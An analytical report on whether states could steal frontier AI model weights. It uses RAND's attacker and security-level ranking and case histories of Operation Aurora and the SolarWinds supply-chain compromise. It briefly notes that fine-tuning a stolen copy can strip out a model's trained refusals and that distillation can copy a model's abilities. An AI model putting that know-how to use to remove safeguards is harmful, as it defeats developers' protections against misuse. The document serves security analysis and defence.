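# What past state cyber espionage campaigns imply about the risk of AI model weights being stolen

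## What model weights are, and how attackers and defences are ranked

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's design and suitable computers can run the model. Whoever copies the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) can therefore use it without the developer's consent or restrictions, and governments are among those with reason to try. State attackers, meaning government agencies and the groups that work for them, have a long public record of breaking into companies and recruiting people inside them, but very little of that record concerns weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Estimates of the risk therefore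 have to rest on what states have done to other targets, and on how an AI developer's defences compare with the ones that failed.

### What a thief gains, and what is still missing

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, plus some that it adds. They start out more or less random. In training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

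Training produces a large file of weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and Our World in Data puts their size on disk at roughly 700 gigabytes, or four bytes per weight. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, estimates that frontier models had reached terabytes by 2024. Moving that much data out of a company unnoticed is harder than moving a document, but a thief only needs a copy, so the original stays in place.

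A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI up to July 2026. By these estimates, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

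Even that understates the thief's saving, because developers also spend heavily on the research that leads up to the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A thief gets the product of all this spending and pays only for the break-in. Spending also keeps growing. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for all purposes at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

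The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these are outside the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, or staff who watch accounts for misuse, and they don't apply to a copy the thief runs elsewhere. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can weaken or remove those refusals. Researchers know this from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on such models as trivial to disable and the models themselves as open to any modification. Stolen weights could be worse in one respect, because a developer who plans to publish a model can prepare for it, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, while a stolen model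 may have had no such preparation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A thief could then pass the unrestricted version on to others, and nobody could recall the copies.

It is less clear how far ahead stolen weights would put a thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only several months. Since anyone can download those models, a thief would gain only those months, or more if the model was stolen before its release. That lead could matter a great deal if the newest model is the first that can do something dangerous. As a general estimate, though, "years" looks too high for as long as open models keep up this pace.

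RAND lists only two things that someone with the weights still needs, which are computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect). In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A single user could easily afford that, but a state that wanted to run many thousands of copies at once would need a great many advanced chips. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. Neither requirement looks like much of an obstacle to a capable state.

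*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study for RAND, contrasts stolen weights with stolen training methods. A thief can use stolen weights at once, with no further research, whereas a stolen training method can improve every later model, but only for someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Weights may reveal some of the methods used to train the model, but they mostly give the thief a single model that will become outdated, without the ability to build the next one.

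One reason to focus on guarding the weights is practical. They are large, and most work with a model does not require reading the whole file, so a developer can keep it behind a narrow interface that returns only the model's answers. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far the developer can isolate it from the outside world.

### Five categories of attacker

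Much of the vocabulary people now use to discuss these defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that is the source of the 2024 figures above. The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and the others came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The team then ranked attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5.

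| Category | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No prepared infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for an insider, few resources but a lot of access |
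| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

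"Infrastructure" here means the servers, tools and footholds an attacker has ready before the operation begins. Attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can, and the figures mark roughly the top of each category on a continuous scale.

OC1 covers hobbyists and more skilled hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers many professionals working alone, and capable groups when the target matters little to them. OC3 is the oddest of the five categories because it combines famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists and industrial spies with insiders who misuse access their employer gave them. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against insiders takes a comparable investment to one against the outside groups, even though the measures only partly overlap.

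OC4 and OC5 are the categories that include state operations, and they differ in priority as much as in skill. The categories describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can appear in both. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations they care about most. Most intrusions by famous state groups are therefore probably not OC5 operations.

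The budgets are also easy to misread, because they cover one operation and states reuse what they have already built. An outsider might estimate that a break-in costs half a million dollars because a suitable software flaw would sell for that much, but an agency that already holds such a flaw pays far less to use it again.

### Five levels of defence

To each category of attacker RAND matched a security level, from SL1 to SL5, which it defined by the attackers that a system at that level can stop:

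- **SL1:** the system can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2:** it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks that are untargeted or take only moderate effort (OC2).
- **SL3:** it can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- **SL4:** it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- **SL5:** someone could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5).

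The wording gets weaker at the top of the scale, which seems deliberate, judging by the rest of the report. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible to achieve, and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. Even so, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name from the scale, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions unchanged.

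RAND defines each security level by an outcome, and for each level it also drew up a benchmark, which lists its estimate of the minimum measures a system would need. These range from ordinary good practice at SL1 to complete isolation of most copies of the weights at SL5. People often use "SL3" to mean either the outcome or the list, which can cause confusion. A company can implement every measure on the list and still lose its weights through a gap the list doesn't cover, or it can skip some measures and protect itself by other means. RAND says explicitly that the benchmarks are for calibration and are not a standard.

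Defences at the upper levels cost money and also make a developer's work slower and less convenient. For example, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft.

### Attack vectors and some basic terms

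An attack vector is a route an attacker can take towards what they want to steal. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional computer security problems: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. A fifth covers vectors specific to AI, such as distillation, in which an attacker trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities without obtaining the weights. The remaining four are harder-to-reach data and networks (through wiretaps, for example), physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees. The physical category extends to armed break-in and military takeover.

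A few terms come up again and again in accounts of real intrusions.

A **zero-day** is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Keeping software up to date does not protect against one, so the defender has to rely on other layers of security to limit the damage.

A **credential** is a password, key or token that proves to a system who someone is. An intruder with a valid credential looks like a legitimate user, which makes the intrusion hard to spot.

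In a **supply-chain compromise**, the attacker tampers with software, hardware or services that the target gets from others. The target then lets the attacker in by installing or using something it trusts, and one tampered product can give the attacker access to many targets at once.

**Dwell time** is the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. A thief who wants model weights has that long to find a very large file and move it out.

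An **air gap** separates a network from the internet and all other networks, so an attacker needs another way across, such as a person or a device that somebody carries in.

### How RAND got from attacks to levels

RAND first looked for cases in which someone had used each candidate attack vector successfully against real systems. A vector without a public case could still make the list if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, as with several of the AI-specific vectors, or if several experts said that real cases existed but were not public. According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors on the list.

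Next, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The team showed them provisional scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted them. The scores below, from Nevo and colleagues, are for the vectors that matter most in the history of state espionage.

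| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Use of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering a single zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A ready supply of many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromise of services and equipment the victim uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
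| Compromise of outside code in the victim's own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to secret material that undermines a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Intentional backdoors in access control systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

On these scores, capable criminals can also use several routes that people associate with spies. Supply-chain compromise and bribery, for example, both get a 4 at OC3. States differ in their ability to use dozens of zero-days, plant employees and, at the highest level, cross air gaps. The report gives different counts of the vectors that only states can use, with about a dozen in its summary and eight in its main text. In its printed scores, at least nine vectors get a 1 for everyone below OC4 and a higher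 score for a state.

RAND then used the scores to draw up initial lists of countermeasures for the benchmarks. Each countermeasure goes in at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it is meant to block. Exposed credentials score 3 even for amateurs, so protection against their misuse starts at SL1. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Planting employees first does so at OC4, so measures against that start at SL4. The rule is cautious because a score of 2 is enough to include a countermeasure, just as a 5 is. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, to allow for measures that depend on each other and for the need to have several layers in case one fails.

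RAND scored each vector against an average technology company with only basic defences, at about SL1. Where a vector attacks one particular defence, RAND assumes the company has that defence. A 5 at OC4 therefore means that a state would very likely succeed with that vector against an ordinary firm, and a developer with much better protection could fare better. A vector counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

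Each score covers a single operation, so the scores understate the danger from repeated attempts. If, for illustration, one attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Some states can each mount more than a hundred serious operations a year, so a low score offers limited reassurance.

The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they did not agree at all about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because the upper half of the scale concerns states, this disagreement is the best reason to look at what states have actually done.

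### How the cases were chosen

The cases that follow have a documented or seriously suspected state role. The campaign against XZ Utils, a piece of widely shared software, is included on suspicion because nobody has publicly proved who was behind it. Each case or group of cases covers a different attack vector, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. For example, a company with excellent software security can still hire a spy. Each case also has a good public record, which is needed to tell which defence would have mattered.

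That last condition skews the selection towards operations that somebody discovered and wrote about. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

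## Operation Aurora, 2009: intellectual property taken from Google and other companies

In 2009, intruders broke into Google and other large companies in a series of attacks that the security firm McAfee named Operation Aurora. They sought source code as well as people's email and other secrets. Like model weights, source code is hard to lock away because a technology company's own engineers work with it every day.

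### How the intruders got in

Most accounts date the start of the campaign to about mid-2009. Google noticed it in mid-December. Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, an extract from a 2021 book by the reporter Nicole Perlroth, tells the story through Google's security staff. The company had just installed alarms across its network, and they went off constantly, nearly always for harmless reasons. An intern checking them saw someone moving between employees' computers and guessed that it was another intern. That evening, senior engineers wondered whether it was an insider looking for salary records, and nobody suggested a foreign state. "We weren't trained to think about spies," Heather Adkins, who ran the information security team, recalled later.

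Within days Google had called in Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, and some 250 employees eventually worked on the case. They ruled out an insider and traced the entry to Google's Beijing office, where several employees had clicked on a link in a chat message. The link led to a website that used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser to give the intruders a foothold. (Microsoft later admitted that it had known of the flaw since September, so "zero-day" is slightly generous. No fix existed, which is what mattered to Google.)

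*"Aurora" Response Recommendations* (Stamos, 2010) describes similar attacks on other companies, drawing on investigations the security company iSEC Partners carried out for several of them. The attackers typically tricked an employee, often in an overseas office, and then collected credentials that gave them access to more of the company's network. They preferred to return through the company's own remote-access service, where they looked like ordinary staff. Every victim iSEC worked with had antivirus software, but it didn't stop the attackers at any stage.

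Google's engineers thought this was the most sophisticated attack they had ever seen. Stamos saw nothing particularly novel in the techniques, but considered the attackers more skilled, patient and tenacious than most companies could handle. His view is probably the better guide to what the operation required, because it is based on attacks on several victims. By RAND's later scores, a capable criminal group could also trick employees and find a single zero-day.

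### What they took, and who says so

In *A new approach to China*, published on 12 January 2010, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, disclosed that an attack originating from China had led to the theft of intellectual property from Google, but he did not say what was stolen. Google also had evidence that a primary goal of the attack was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers mostly failed to do this. They appeared to have reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any email.

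During the investigation, Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other advocates of human rights in China. Google treated this as a separate matter. The outsiders had most likely tricked the users or infected their computers rather than breached Google.

Google has never specified which intellectual property it lost. The most detailed account is in the New York Times article *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010), which relies on one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the investigation. According to that person, the intruders took the source code of Gaia, the system that signs users in to almost all of Google's services. They seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers, possibly from an internal staff directory. They tried those developers' computers first, then gained control of the repository where the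 team stored its code. They sent the code to machines at a hosting company in Texas, and it could not be traced further. The theft took less than two days. The intruders did not appear to have taken any Gmail users' passwords. Google declined to comment on the new details.

Google itself later supported part of this account. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, interviewed the company for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The review, citing Google, reports that the group believed to be behind Aurora wanted to know where to find the source code for account logins, which engineers worked on it, and how companies managed the cryptographic keys involved. This closely matches the anonymous source's story, but it confirms only what the intruders wanted, not that they took Gaia.

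A login system's code is useful mainly for further break-ins, because a careful reader may find flaws that its makers missed. George Kurtz, then McAfee's chief technology officer, argued that anyone who got into such a repository could also do something worse and alter the code, according to CRN's *RSA*, a March 2010 report from the RSA security conference. Experts who spoke to Markoff thought it would have been remarkably difficult to insert a back door into Gaia and get it into Google's data centres, especially once Google knew of the theft. No public evidence suggests that anyone did so.

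In May 2013, current and former American officials said the intruders had also breached a database of court orders that allowed the authorities to monitor Gmail users, according to a Washington Post report carried in The Japan Times as *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013). The intruders apparently wanted to learn which Chinese agents in the United States were being watched, and the officials did not know how much they had found out. Google did not mention this breach in its 2010 announcement. iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring* noted that recent remarks by a Microsoft executive seemed to support the story. The breach is plausible but less certain than the theft of intellectual property, because the evidence still comes mainly from unnamed officials.

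Google announced that at least 20 other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals, had also been attacked. A month later Stamos wrote that Google had notified more than 30 companies and that the attackers may have targeted over a hundred, although it was hard to tell how closely the attackers in these cases were related. Very few of the companies ever came forward. Markoff reported that investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years at one prominent Silicon Valley firm.

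### Who was behind it

Google blamed attackers in China but did not accuse the government. Two days after the announcement, *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reported that it was still unclear who was responsible.

The early technical evidence linking the attacks to the Chinese government was thin. Investigators traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese campuses, but an attacker can route traffic through someone else's machines, and both schools denied involvement. Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated* reports that the security firm HBGary found traces of Chinese origin in the malware. HBGary also identified the owner of an internet service from which many of the attacks came, but had no sign that the owner was directly involved. The article even gives money as the likely motive. A leaked American embassy cable relayed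 a claim that the Politburo had directed the intrusion into Google, but the claim came from a single Chinese contact.

The group's longer record is more convincing evidence of state direction. Mandiant had encountered these attackers before and, according to Perlroth, knew them as a contractor for the Chinese government. In 2023 Google's analysts linked the group to a 2011 theft from RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people, and to at least one entity tied to the attackers who had just broken into Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board treats the Microsoft attackers as affiliated with China and reports that researchers have tracked them for over 20 years. An ordinary criminal gang would also have little obvious use for surveillance orders or activists' email. State direction looks very likely, though nobody has proved it publicly.

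### How close the parallel with model weights is

RAND names Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2009 Google was rich and employed many excellent engineers, one of whom, Morgan Marquis-Boire, compared its security to that of a nuclear enrichment plant.

Much of the victims' weakness lay inside their networks. Kurtz told the trade magazine CIO that many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their code repositories broadly accessible to anyone who had got past the outer defences, and that most kept few records of who did what with the code. McAfee sold security products, so it had an incentive to overstate the problem, and CIO reported that the flaws McAfee had found in Google's repository software had little to do with the attacks. But Perforce (2010), which made that software, agreed that hackers seeking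 intellectual property would naturally look in code repositories.

Opening a code repository to colleagues is reasonable, because engineers work faster when they can read and reuse each other's code. But it also exposes the code to any intruder who can pass for a colleague. AI developers face the same temptation with model weights. Researchers want to load, change and test a model without asking for permission each time, but every computer that can read the full weights gives attackers another target.

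The parallel between source code and model weights is weaker for access control, because a developer can restrict weights much more tightly than Google could have restricted its code. Programmers have to read source code to change it, and the code for one system is small enough to copy quickly. Weights are far larger, and most work with a model can go through a narrow interface.

After a theft, though, an AI developer is worse off than Google was. Google could change Gaia once it knew that someone had the code, and each change made the stolen copy a little less useful, but nobody can make stolen weights stop working.

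The motive was also different, because the intruders were reportedly interested mostly in people, and the login code was a way to get to them. There is no public sign that anyone used Google's code to build a competing service. Aurora is good evidence that state attackers can reach a technology company's core files, but weak evidence of how hard a state would try to steal a technology it wants to use itself. The thefts of military aircraft designs are a better comparison for that.

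### How Google rebuilt its internal access

Google's main structural response was to stop trusting its office network. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates the start of the project, called BeyondCorp, to 2010. Until then, employees inside the corporate network had all the access that came with it, and those outside were locked out. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that an attacker who breaches the perimeter of such a network has relatively easy access to everything behind it.

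Under the new system, a device gains no trust from being in the office or on the office network. A second *BeyondCorp* paper, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), describes access that depends on the device, its condition and the person using it. A central inventory tracks every known device, and another component determines how far to trust each one. Employees reach internal services through a gateway, which checks each request with a central service. That service allows or denies the request, taking into account the access policy, the trust in the device, the resource requested and the user's current credentials.

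Google (2019) described four initial levels of trust for devices. Untrusted devices could reach only public data, and some sensitive actions required a device at the highest level. The company also had to decide what access each job needed, and Saltonstall told eWeek that one question was who needed access to source code.

If BeyondCorp had been in place in 2009, an employee in Beijing could still have clicked on the link, and the intruders could still have taken over the computer. But they could have used it to reach only what its user's permissions and the computer's own condition allowed, so it would have been much less useful to them. They would have needed the machine of someone who worked on Gaia. According to Markoff, they targeted those machines anyway, so BeyondCorp looks like a serious obstacle to this kind of attack but not a complete defense.

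Google also changed the login system that the intruders had been studying. It now records as many login tokens as possible when it issues them, so that it can recognise forgeries, and it replaces cryptographic keys automatically where it can. Staff log in with a physical security device as well as a password. The Cyber Safety Review Board credits Google and other large cloud companies with learning from Aurora, and faults Microsoft for not doing enough in response.

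The redesign was expensive and slow. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* puts the company's new investment in security after Aurora at billions of dollars, though it is promotional material for a film series. In 2014, four years after the move began, Ward was still describing it in the present tense. An AI developer that started a similar redesign only after its weights were stolen would finish it long after the theft.

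### What the lack of a known repeat is worth

Nobody has publicly reported another theft from Google like Aurora. But Google was among the victims of a North Korean-led operation against security researchers in January 2021, according to Chronicle's *Meet Google's Detection and Response Team in HACKING GOOGLE*. American prosecutors have also won a conviction against a Google employee for taking AI secrets, and a system like BeyondCorp does little to stop people from misusing access that their jobs give them.

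The silence about a second theft is more reassuring if Google would probably have discovered and announced one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that such a theft is as likely as not to have happened. If Google would discover and announce a theft 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. If the figure is 30%, the estimate should fall only to about 41%.

The true figure is unknown. Google's openness in 2010 and its investment since then are reasons to estimate it as fairly high. But most of the other Aurora victims did not speak publicly, and one failed to detect its intruders for more than two years, which are reasons to estimate it lower. Even if there has been no second theft, BeyondCorp may not be the only reason, since attackers linked to the same group were found at RSA and Microsoft instead.

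## SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020: one supplier's update opens thousands of networks

Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors and manages computer networks, and hid a back door in Orion's updates. Customers installed the back door when they updated Orion, which let Russian intelligence into many organisations without anyone there doing anything wrong. In Operation Aurora, ten years earlier, the intruders had usually needed somebody at each company to click on a link.

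In April 2021 the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), with high confidence. Private investigators were a little more cautious at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of FireEye, the security company that discovered the operation, thought the traces looked most like Russian work and unlike that of China, North Korea or Iran. CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired to investigate, could neither confirm nor contradict this. A note added in May 2022 to FireEye's first report on the back door, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), attributes the operation to APT29, a group that the American government identifies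 with the SVR. The attribution is therefore considerably firmer than the one for Aurora.

### From first access to discovery

SolarWinds could not establish how the intruders first got in. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which the company published in May 2021, narrowed the likely methods to exploiting a zero-day in another firm's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee.

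The estimated start of the intrusion moved earlier as the investigation went on. In January 2021, Krebs on Security (2021) reported SolarWinds' finding that the intruders had reached its development systems on 4 September 2019. By May, the company had evidence that they had used stolen credentials to study those systems and its email for at least nine months before October 2019. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, accordingly puts the start as early as January 2019 in its report *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

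In October 2019 the intruders put harmless code into an Orion release to test whether it would reach customers unnoticed, and it did. They then took about four months to prepare the real back door. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* gives the main dates for the tampering, and *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) gives those for the discovery.

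| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders have access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | Customers receive an Orion release with harmless test code |
| 20 February 2020 | Intruders begin inserting the back door into Orion |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the tampered updates |
| June 2020 | Intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| Late November 2020 | FireEye notices an intruder in its own network |
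| 8 December 2020 | FireEye announces that a state has probably attacked it |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about the back door |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings |

The intruders spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before they did anything that could harm a customer. They stopped tampering with Orion about six months before anyone caught them, probably because they already had access to more networks than they could use.

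### Why customers' defences accepted the update

A software company's engineers write source code, and an automated build system turns it into a finished program. The company then adds a digital signature, which lets a customer's computer check that the file came from the company and has not been changed since it was signed.

The SolarWinds intruders added a back door to the program during the build, before the company signed it, so the signature was genuine. FireEye found that SolarWinds had signed one tampered component on 24 March 2020. A valid signature proves who released a file, but a customer still has to trust that the supplier knew what was in it. SolarWinds' engineers would not have found the back door by rereading their stored source code, because the intruders had not changed it.

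The update looked routine. Its description listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. The back door did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, so an administrator who later saw something odd would have had little reason to connect it with the update. The back door's network traffic resembled Orion's, and it had enough system privileges to switch off many of the security programs it found.

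Delaying updates to see whether other customers had problems would not have helped much. Nearly nine months passed between the signing of the compromised update on 24 March and FireEye's report. A customer that delayed every update by six months would still have installed it before anyone knew it was compromised, and would have left many known flaws unpatched in the meantime.

### From 18,000 customers to about a hundred victims

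When the tampering was discovered, SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, of whom roughly 33,000 used Orion. The company estimated in a securities filing that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a tampered version (Krebs on Security, 2020). It later explained that this figure counted downloads. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact its operators.

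The intruders entered only a small fraction of the networks open to them. Anne Neuberger, who led the government's response, gave the official count at a White House briefing in February 2021 (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's count to the Senate a few days later.

| Count | Who gave it | What it covers |
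|---|---|---|
| Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds | Customers that downloaded a tampered version |
| More than 16,000 | White House | Computer systems the SVR could have spied on or disrupted |
| 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | White House | Organisations known to be compromised by February 2021 |
| Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds | Customers whose servers communicated with the attackers, estimated from a sample of internet records |
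| About 60 | Microsoft, to the Senate Intelligence Committee | Victims that Microsoft identified among its own customers |

The last three figures differ because they measure different things. Microsoft could see only intrusions that reached its cloud services. SolarWinds counted only customers reached through Orion, whereas the government's figure seems to cover the whole campaign. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the tampered Orion updates as only one of the ways the attackers got in. At the hearing, senators cited a Wall Street Journal report that as many as 30% of the victims had not been reached through SolarWinds. If that share applies to the government's total of about 109, about 76 victims were reached through Orion, which fits SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100. This check is rough because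 the newspaper may have counted a different set of victims.

The intruders targeted about one in 180 of the customers that downloaded a tampered version, and they did not choose them at random. Neuberger told reporters that many of the companies were technology firms, including some whose products could be used for further intrusions. Of the 60 or so victims that Microsoft identified, 82% were outside government. Smith suspected that the intruders used some victims to reach government networks, and entered technology companies partly to learn what those companies knew about the SVR's methods. The one-in-180 figure may therefore understate the risk to an AI developer that used Orion.

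### What the intruders did next

Mandia told the Senate that the intruders inside FireEye first took the credentials and keys that would let them log in as its staff. At some victims, they also forged proof of identity. Many organisations run a system that confirms their employees' identities to outside cloud services. An intruder who gains control of that system's secrets can forge that confirmation and log in as any user without a password or a second login code. George Kurtz, a former McAfee executive who had since co-founded CrowdStrike, pointed out that researchers had publicly described this technique in 2017.

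From then on, the intruders looked like employees. FireEye observed that they routinely removed their back doors once they could log in normally, so deleting the tampered software from Orion did not shut them out. Within days of the discovery, FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy used a feature of the Orion back door to disable it, but Mandia warned that this did not expel intruders from networks they had already entered.

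The intruders searched for particular people and keywords, read email and documents, and took source code or software they wanted. They also took tools that FireEye used to test its customers' defences. According to Mandia, they could have seized a master account that opened everything, but they chose to get a separate key for each place they wanted to enter. This took more work but made them harder to notice.

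SolarWinds probably lost source code too. Its investigators found that the intruders had gathered files that appeared to contain the code of Orion and other products, and had moved files to a machine from which they could send them out. After five months, the company still could not tell what was in the files that were moved. An AI developer that discovers an intrusion late may also never learn for certain whether the thieves got a copy of its weights, although stealing terabytes of weights leaves more of a trace than stealing source code.

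### Microsoft's source code

Microsoft was also a victim. According to Microsoft (2021), the intruders first viewed a file in one of its source code repositories in late November 2020. They lost access when the company secured the affected accounts after detecting unusual activity in December, but they kept trying to get back in until early January 2021.

In nearly all the repositories they reached, the intruders looked at only a few files that turned up in their searches. In a small number they went further, in some cases downloading code, including small parts of Azure (Microsoft's cloud platform), the Exchange email system and Intune, which manages companies' devices. Some of the Azure code concerned security and identity, much like the login code that the Aurora intruders reportedly took from Google.

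The intruders' search terms suggest that they were looking for credentials that programmers had left in the code. Microsoft forbids this practice, and it found no working credentials for its live systems in the repositories. It also found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer data or used forged proof of identity against its corporate systems. All of this comes from Microsoft, but the company admitted the downloads, which makes the rest easier to believe.

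Smith told the Senate that every Microsoft employee could see the source code and that the company's security did not depend on keeping it secret. That policy makes sense for a company that sells finished programs and online services, but it would not suit model weights, because the main harm is that someone else has a copy.

### How FireEye found the intruders

To log in as a FireEye employee, the intruders registered a second phone to receive that person's login codes, which triggered an alert in late November 2020. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye's staff followed this one up and learned that the employee had not registered a new phone.

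More than 100 people then worked on the case almost around the clock. They followed every lead and still did not know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace of the intrusion was on a server that ran Orion, so they took apart the software, which Mandia called the last place anyone would look. The update held 18,000 files, about 3,500 of them programs, and the investigators went through more than a million lines of machine-level instructions before they found the back door.

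Others had seen earlier signs. SolarWinds later identified two customer reports that may have been connected with the back door. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The second came in November 2020, and SolarWinds missed the back door again. Mandia recalled that nobody in the government was surprised when FireEye described what it had found. He thought people had noticed strange behaviour on certain networks but could not explain it until they knew about Orion.

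The intruders controlled the operation from servers inside the United States. Neuberger explained that the intelligence agencies largely cannot see into private networks there, and she believed this had made the operation harder to observe.

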